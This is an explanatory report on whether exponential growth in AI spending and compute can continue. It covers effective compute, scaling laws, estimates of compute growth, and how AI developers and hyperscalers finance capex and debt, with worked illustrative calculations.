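# Whether exponential growth in AI spending and compute can continue, and what slower returns would mean for forecasts of AI progress

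## How spending, compute and capability are connected

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 independent experts, attributes most of the past decade's advances in artificial intelligence (AI) to training models with more computing power. It estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, costs about $500 million in computing alone. It also cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. How long this growth can last, and what would happen to AI progress if it slowed, depend on how well developers can turn money into computing, computing into trained models, and trained models into useful abilities.

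### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing work used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. The specialised chips that do this work differ in speed, so analysts often state capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

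Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Inference is running the finished model, which takes compute every time the model answers or acts.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. Developers use reinforcement learning to build reasoning systems. These write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they also need more inference compute.

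*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives the rule of thumb that running a language model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes. Training takes about 6, because it must also work out how to change the parameters. Pretraining a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so pretraining uses as much compute as writing 30 billion answers. If reasoning lengthens each answer to 20,000 tokens, the same compute covers 1.5 billion answers.

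Reinforcement learning involves both inference and training, since the model has to generate attempts, often several for each task, before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass through the model to write an attempt, one pass through a reference copy to evaluate the same text, and a full training update. Together these take about 10 FLOP per parameter for each token (2 + 2 + 6), compared with 6 in pretraining.

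Developers pay for more than the training run that produces a finished model. AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, according to Bengio and colleagues. A company's total compute and the compute in its largest training run can therefore grow at different rates, so a growth figure means little unless it is clear which one it describes.

### From dollars to effective compute

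Much of the money passes through hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their spending on chips and buildings is called capital expenditure, or capex. AI developers rent capacity from them or build their own. Either way, new capacity comes into use some time after the money is committed, so the compute available today depends on earlier decisions.

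How much compute a dollar buys depends on the speed of the chip, its price and the time it stays in service. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, worked through this calculation in 2023. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a $5,000 chip provided about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar over its lifetime. The largest training run of that year cost $61 million by the same model's estimate. Multiplying the two gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which fits the rough size of 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI gave for the largest run up to then. Those amounts are history, but the multiplication is the same today. For changes over time it becomes:

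**growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar**

Growth here means the factor by which something multiplies in a year, so 3x is a tripling.

Better methods also increase algorithmic efficiency, which means that developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 a developer could match the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, with 44 times less compute.

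Effective compute combines the two kinds of gain. It is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, or, put differently, the compute that a developer would have needed to get the same result with the base year's methods. For the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018, Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency and arrived at a 7.5 million-fold growth in effective compute. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, partly because the 25-fold gain came from image recognition alone. The formula is:

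**growth in effective compute = growth in compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency**

"Algorithmic" is a somewhat misleading word for the second factor, which also includes better training data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece in Epoch AI's newsletter, raises the possibility that data accounts for most of the gain.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year spending grows 3x, chips become 1.3x more cost-effective and algorithms become 3x more efficient. Then suppose that growth in spending falls to 1.25x a year and nothing else changes.

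| Growth per year (illustrative) | Fast spending | Slow spending |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3x | 1.25x |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| **Compute** | **about 3.9x** | **about 1.6x** |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 3x |
| **Effective compute** | **about 12x** | **about 4.9x** |

The starting values are plausible. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page for November 2026 puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means algorithmic efficiency grew about 2.8x a year.

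Even with slow spending growth of a quarter each year, effective compute grows almost fivefold annually. A tenfold gain takes about 17 months, compared with 11 when spending grows faster. This difference compounds, so after three years effective compute has grown about 116-fold with slow spending growth and about 1,600-fold with faster growth.

It is a strong assumption that nothing else changes, because progress in algorithms may itself depend on compute. Epoch AI's older essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives two reasons. Some methods work well only at large scale, and finding good methods may take many experiments, which use compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the dependence on scale. It found that the efficiency gain from a new algorithm can grow with training compute,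 so part of what looks like a stream of inventions may come from running a few of them at larger scale.

In the theoretical model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of capability. If algorithmic efficiency in the example slowed in the same proportion as compute, with both measured on a logarithmic scale, its growth would drop from 3x to about 1.5x a year. Effective compute would then grow about 2.4x a year instead of 4.9x, so the 4.9x figure is probably optimistic if spending slows.

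### Why costs multiply while capability rises steadily

Researchers describe the link between compute and capability with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as compute, model size or data grow. Capability does not simply rise in proportion to compute. Bengio and colleagues write that ten times more training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and that this relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They add that the pattern is drawn from past observations and could break down at scales nobody has tried.

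Improvement depends on the multiple by which compute grows rather than on the amount added. On a hypothetical scale where every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and with no change in chips or algorithms, if a $1 million run scores 10, a $10 million run scores 20, a $100 million run 30 and a $1 billion run 40. The last 10 points cost an extra $900 million, and the 10 before them cost an extra $90 million. A developer whose budget grows tenfold every two years gains an average of 5 points a year for as long as it can sustain that growth, while one that adds the same number of dollars each year gains fewer points each year.

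Better chips and algorithms lower the cost of reaching any given level of capability, but spending at the frontier can still rise. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. First, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Second, a fixed budget reaches a higher level than before, and the developers with the largest budgets use this to go further. A business that needs only last year's capability therefore pays less over time, while companies at the frontier pay more because they are always trying to reach a level that nobody has reached yet.

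Most users care little about a model's prediction error, so forecasters use broader measures of capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, combines scores from many benchmarks (standardised tests) into a single scale of general capability, so models can still be compared when any one test has become too easy to distinguish them.

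"Steady" progress means different things for the index and for time horizons. The index's statistical method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single numerical scale. Steady progress on this scale means gaining about the same number of points each year, though a point has no natural unit and Epoch AI itself calls an index value on its own an abstract number. Time horizons are measured in minutes and hours, and steady progress means that they double at regular intervals. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reports a roughly straight line between the logarithm of training compute and the logarithm of the time horizon within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This means that each doubling of compute multiplies the horizon by about the same factor. Accurate charts of the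 same models can therefore show time horizons curving steeply upwards and index points rising in a straight line.

### Growth of inputs and returns to inputs

When people argue about whether AI progress will slow, they often confuse growth in inputs with returns, meaning how much capability improves with each further multiple of input. Growth in inputs depends on finance, chip factories, electricity, construction and the supply of data. Returns depend on how models learn, and could in principle be disappointing even for a developer with all the money and electricity it wanted.

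If budgets took four years to grow tenfold instead of two, each tenfold increase would still bring 10 points on the invented scale above, but progress would be half as fast. Faster budget growth would restore the old pace. Progress would also slow by half if budgets kept growing tenfold every two years but each tenfold increase brought only 5 points. Restoring the old pace would then take a hundredfold increase every two years, or a better method. Telling the two cases apart requires figures for compute as well as test scores.

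The phrase "diminishing returns" adds to the confusion because it can mean two things. The first is that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, so each gain costs ten times as much as the one before. This was true throughout the years of rapid progress, and progress can continue at the same pace as long as compute keeps multiplying. The second is that each tenfold increase brings a smaller gain than the last, which would slow progress even if compute growth held up. Evidence that AI is becoming more expensive to improve supports the first meaning but is often presented as evidence for the second.

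Growth in spending and compute is logically separate from the returns it brings, but the two are linked through revenue. Bengio and colleagues warn that if investments of hundreds of billions of dollars fail to earn enough, companies may sharply reduce spending on scaling, which would substantially slow growth in training compute. This could happen even if chips and power were available and the scaling laws still held, because those laws predict technical measures, not what customers will pay. GPT-4.5, for example, improved about as much as scaling laws implied, but OpenAI still discontinued it.

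## How fast AI compute is growing

Published growth rates for AI compute range from about 2.5x to 5x a year, mostly because they measure different things. One covers the largest training runs, while others cover a company's bills, the largest data centre or all AI chips sold worldwide. Nearly all come from Epoch AI, so they share assumptions and are not independent checks on each other.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period or date of estimate |
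|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest known training runs | about 5x | since 2020 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | about 4x | November 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | about 3x | November 2026 |
| Computing capacity that OpenAI uses | about 4x | end of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre | about 3.3x (doubling every seven months) | since August 2024 |
| Capacity of new AI chips sold worldwide | about 2.5x | since 2024 |

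Over three years, growth of 2.5x a year multiplies compute about 16-fold, while growth of 5x multiplies it 125-fold.

### Chips sold, chips installed and dollars spent

The broadest measure is the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia's H100 arrived just after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that it has doubled about every nine months since 2024. There are signs that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

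Quarterly sales are also uneven. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their total computing power grew even more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster.

Sales add to the stock of chips already in use, and that stock can grow at a different rate from sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Josh You, estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while 2.7 times as much new capacity was installed as in 2024. If new capacity keeps growing at a constant rate, growth in the stock gradually approaches that rate, so sales growth of 2.5x a year would eventually slow the stock's growth from 3x to 2.5x a year.

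Chip makers generally record a sale on delivery, but the buyer still has to install the chips. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. Faults can add to the delay. Overheating racks reportedly set back many installations of Nvidia's GB200 systems by months in early 2025. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. You estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. A constant delay lowers installed capacity at any date but does not change how fast it grows.

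H100-equivalents only approximate real performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database compares chips by their theoretical peak number of 8-bit operations, but real performance also depends on memory and on communication between chips. An index that includes both factors suggests that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x, according to Epoch AI.

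Spending is an even less direct measure of compute growth. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so compute should normally grow faster than spending. But Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their capacity, and rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

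One contract suggests that the price of renting AI compute has more than doubled since 2024. From October 2026, Google is to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), for $920 million a month. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats these as about 280,000 H100-equivalents, so the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. The same document estimates about $1.95 for Anthropic in 2024. A single deal may include a premium, but if prices are rising like this, spending is growing faster than compute.

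OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Power roughly tripled each year, and computing capacity grew faster, about fourfold, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's reported cloud bill grew only 2.4x in 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, partly because the bill covers the whole year while the power figures are for year-end.

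Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's capacity from these bills, after adjusting for the timing. For the end of 2025, this gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, compared with 384,000 from power. OpenAI's capacity therefore grew about 3.2x during 2025 based on the bills, or 4.5x based on power. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they need fewer assumptions, but the usual estimate of 4x a year is still rough.

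### Why the largest known training run is a poor guide

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x. This is the highest growth rate in the table, but it has the weakest recent data. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The leading companies rarely publish such figures, so there may well have been larger runs since. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which it labels "speculative", has a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

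By the end of 2025, the chips for a training run larger than Grok 4's already existed. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete around 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, those 70 runs would total 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly three times as much as Grok 4 took.

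The largest AI data centres have kept growing. xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis set the record when it opened in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 had reached about 1.1 million by mid-2026. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centres is Meta's Hyperion, which is due to have 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Doubling every seven months would give about 5.2 million by then, so the plans known in mid-2026 imply some slowing unless a larger site is added.

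The compute used in training runs has grown partly because the largest sites have grown and partly because the runs last longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. Multiplied by growth of 3.3x a year for the largest site, this gives about 4.6x, close to the measured 5x. Training time cannot keep growing at this rate, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x, unless developers added chips faster.

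Developers do not always use the compute they have for a larger training run. GPT-5, for example, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only months earlier. Training compute had grown about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT models. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer.

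Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in which stage of training gained most from extra compute. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for all later training. New reinforcement learning methods for reasoning then made the later stages much more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training.

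OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But it would have needed more tasks for the model to practise on, and more experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models were better than its own at coding. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI instead pushed the new methods as far as it could on a smaller model.

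GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that the dip in training compute would be temporary and that GPT-6 would probably be trained with more compute than GPT-4.5, although a shortage of data or training tasks could prevent this. Its reasoning was that developers could multiply the compute used for reinforcement learning without adding much to the total while it was a small share, but once it makes up most of training compute, tripling it almost triples the total.

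The 5x-a-year figure also describes the largest models, which are not always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Some that used more, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform their rivals.

### How developers divide their compute

Final training runs take up a small part of what developers spend on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The paper estimates the cost of the final runs from each model's estimated FLOP and assumptions about rental prices and how fully the chips were used. These runs made up 9.6% of research compute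 spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, models that the companies never released, and generating training data.

The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error. They also measure spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

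Inference takes another large part of total compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Anthropic still spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. Customer demand may shift more compute to inference. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) informally estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips could serve grows 3x to 4x a year, while demand for tokens grows about 10x.

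If half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research, and a tenth of that went to final training runs, as in 2024, those runs took about 5% of the total. OpenAI could then have quadrupled spending on them without adding chips by raising their share to 20%, but this would have left less compute for experiments or customers. A developer can therefore keep enlarging its training runs for a while after growth in its total compute slows, and it can also train a smaller model while its total compute grows quickly.

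### How long can leading developers outgrow the industry?

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's compute. They own very little of it themselves. Five hyperscalers hold about 71% of the world total, and much of that serves other customers or uses such as ranking posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates how much the five leading developers used at the end of 2025:

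| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These estimates total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million in operation if installation takes one quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 18%.

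You's argument about what happens next starts with these two companies at a 20% share. He supposes that their compute grows 4x a year, as OpenAI's did up to 2025, while the world's grows 3x. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year:

**share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ**

This gives the two companies about 41% of the world's AI compute after two and a half years and 84% after five, which You rounds to about 80%. Shortly after that they would be using all of it, and their compute could then grow only as fast as total supply.

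You calls this a naive illustration, and the result is sensitive to the assumed growth rates. If the world's compute grows 2.5x a year, in line with recent chip sales, the two companies double their share in about a year and a half and reach 80% in about three years. But OpenAI's growth may be slowing too. It internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, its power capacity would grow 2.5x a year. With the same gains in compute per watt as before, its computing capacity would grow about 3.3x a year, and the two companies' share would grow on roughly You's original timetable.

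Each developer has less room to grow if all five are expanding. Starting from 38% of the world's supply, they would use all of it in about three and a half years if their compute grew 4x a year while the world's grew 3x. They may also struggle to get more compute, since long-term contracts already cover much of the capacity. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Anthropic's share rose and SpaceXAI's fell, but the combined share of the five stayed the same.

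Once leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the industry's compute, their own compute can keep growing 4x a year only if the whole industry's does. You writes that capex would then have to more than double every year, even with better chips. On his own figures it would have to triple, because compute per dollar has historically improved 1.3x a year, and 4 divided by 1.3 is about 3.1. Data from 2025 give a more favourable estimate. Hyperscaler capex grew 70% that year and newly installed capacity grew 2.7x, which suggests that each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much compute as the year before. Capex would still have to grow 2.5x a year. At growth rates of 2.5x to 3.1x, capex would rise from the $1 trillion that You assumes for 2027 to between $6 trillion and $10 trillion in 2029, which he considers possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

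Slower growth in supply need not halt AI development, because the stock of compute keeps growing even when spending is flat. Suppose the stock tripled over the past year, spending then stays flat, each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, and no chips wear out. The stock would grow about 1.9x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third. After three years it would be about 4.5 times its starting size, compared with 27 times if it had kept tripling every year. Developers could also keep running experiments and training new models on their existing chips.

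## Whether the money will keep coming

The money for AI compute comes from customers who pay for AI services and from investors who expect more customers to pay later. Customers pay developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers pay cloud companies for compute, and the cloud companies buy chips and data centres. Any company in this chain can spend more than it earns as long as someone lends it money or buys its shares. In 2026, even some hyperscalers came to depend on outside money.

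### What developers earn and what they owe

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter, but 47% a quarter still compounds to about 4.7x a year.

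OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an operating loss of $10.9 billion. These figures come from *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian summary of reports in the financial press. OpenAI's revenue is not fully comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

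Anthropic was much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, including $2.4 billion on serving customers. Most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic could therefore become very profitable by cutting research, but that would slow its work on new models.

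Anthropic's compute costs have lately grown faster than its sales. It earned $2.08 of revenue per dollar spent on compute in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question*. Ashika Institutional Equities, a brokerage, estimates that Anthropic needs $1.20 to $1.25 of revenue per dollar of compute to cover its operating costs.

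Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages about $106 billion a year, compared with the roughly $40 billion a year Anthropic now spends on compute. On Ashika's break-even ratio, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $130 billion a year, or 1.6 times its October run rate. This looks achievable at recent growth rates, but the commitments would not sustain the growth in Anthropic's compute spending for long. If annual spending kept growing 4x a year, the total spent from now on would reach $451.6 billion by late 2028.

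Anthropic has little freedom to cancel its spending commitments. It can leave its contracts with Broadcom, Google and Amazon, worth at least $386 billion together, only if something goes badly wrong, such as a default or a serious breach by the supplier. The main exception is a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, roughly 1% of what Anthropic has since committed to spend. The company is trying to close this gap by offering discounts to customers who sign fixed contracts for several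 years.

### Capex has caught up with cash flow

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They raised their full-year capex plans by about $90 billion between January and October.

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
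| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion (remainder of the total) | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |

The five hyperscalers, including Oracle, spent $330 billion in the first half of 2026, and analysts expect them to spend another $469 billion in the second, according to Mint. That would bring the year's total to about $800 billion. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) put a forecast of $600 billion for 2026 at 36% above the 2025 level, which implies that they spent about $440 billion in 2025. Capex would therefore grow about 80% in a year. Some of it is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

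Capex is growing much faster than the cash the companies' operations bring in, so their free cash flow, which is the difference between the two, is shrinking. Fitzgerald puts free cash flow for the four largest spenders at $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, shows how quickly a profitable company can come to need outside money. Its operating income rose 30% in a year to $40.6 billion, and revenue at Google Cloud doubled. But its capex was 121% of its operating cash flow, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). In June it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that its stock fell more than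 11% after the third-quarter results. Investors were worried about slower growth in search revenue as well as capex.

Capex at the five hyperscalers has grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, according to the Epoch AI analysis in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Epoch AI expected capex to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued from that point, capex would exceed cash flow by 38% after one year and 91% after two. Outside investors would be funding over a quarter of capex in late 2027 and almost half in late 2028, even if the companies stopped paying dividends and buying back shares.

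### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The investment banks UBS and Morgan Stanley both expect capex to grow quickly in 2027 and then slow sharply. Asianet Newsable reports UBS's November 2026 forecast. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) gives figures from TrendForce, a market research firm that follows nine cloud providers, including four in China.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
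|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, all AI capex | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Growth implied by UBS | not given | 40% | 7% |
| Growth, Morgan Stanley | 93% | 61% | 14% |
| Growth, TrendForce | 106% | 60% | not given |

Capex growth of 7% to 14% in 2028 would be far too little to keep compute growing at its recent pace. If each dollar buys 1.3 to 1.6 times as much compute as the year before, new capacity would grow only about 1.4x to 1.8x that year, compared with recent growth of 2.5x in chip sales.

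Forecasters have consistently underestimated this boom by a wide margin. Mint reports a Barron's analysis which found that analysts have raised their 2027 capex estimates for the five hyperscalers by 183% on average, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. The consensus forecast for 2026 also rose during the year itself, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

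An ordinary upward revision of 33% would raise UBS's $1.5 trillion forecast for 2028 to $2 trillion, and a revision of 183% would raise it to more than $4 trillion. The record of past revisions is a good reason to distrust the exact figures for 2028, but it comes from a period when hyperscalers could pay for most of each increase themselves. Analysts may also be slow to lower their forecasts when the boom ends.

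Rising prices account for some of the growth in capex. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise by more than 90% in 2027 but the number shipped to rise by only 36%, so the average server would cost about 40% more. Newer servers are more powerful, but TrendForce attributes part of the price increase to shortages, especially of memory. Capex can therefore exceed the forecasts without buying as much extra compute as the dollar figures suggest.

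### How suppliers help Anthropic borrow

Developers can also get compute without owning chips or paying for them upfront. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this with $34.5 billion of debt, which pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs.

A company called AI XPV Platform exists only to carry out the deal. It borrows from investors led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, with Blackstone and several global banks. It then buys racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

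Investors lend the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the amount lent stays roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. They expect to have lent around $24 billion by summer 2027.

Lenders had little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a bad year, so Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, guaranteed most of the debt. The debt has three tranches, which are portions with different rights to repayment:

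| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | yes | before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes | before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no | last |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted while investors were still owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $15 billion. The A1 and A2 investors, who are owed $30 billion, would get all of that money, and Broadcom would pay them the other $15 billion. The B investors would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B investors would recover $2 billion. Broadcom could also take over the lease instead of having the racks sold. Its total exposure reportedly cannot exceed $29 billion.

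Investors in B charge 8.5% because they depend on Anthropic's payments and on the resale value of chips that may be out of date. Investors in A2 accept 5.75% because Broadcom guarantees their debt and they are repaid first. The 2.75-percentage-point difference reflects both protections, so the guarantee alone is worth less than that. On $24 billion of debt, the difference is $660 million a year.

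Anthropic's data centres use a similar arrangement. Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build sites with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the sites and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with this support, the debt for one site, Lake Mariner in New York, carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that lenders still see considerable risk, for example from construction delays.

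### Whether finance is the limit

Epoch AI concludes from these deals that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year when it announced the programme in November 2025. Nearly $50 billion of debt still followed, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Investors even lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee.

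Later events support the conclusion. In November 2026 Anthropic made the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange) on record. It sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), and another $26 billion of shares privately, raising about $105 billion in total before fees. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the shares rose 17% on their first day, even though the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology shares, had fallen more than 11% since early October.

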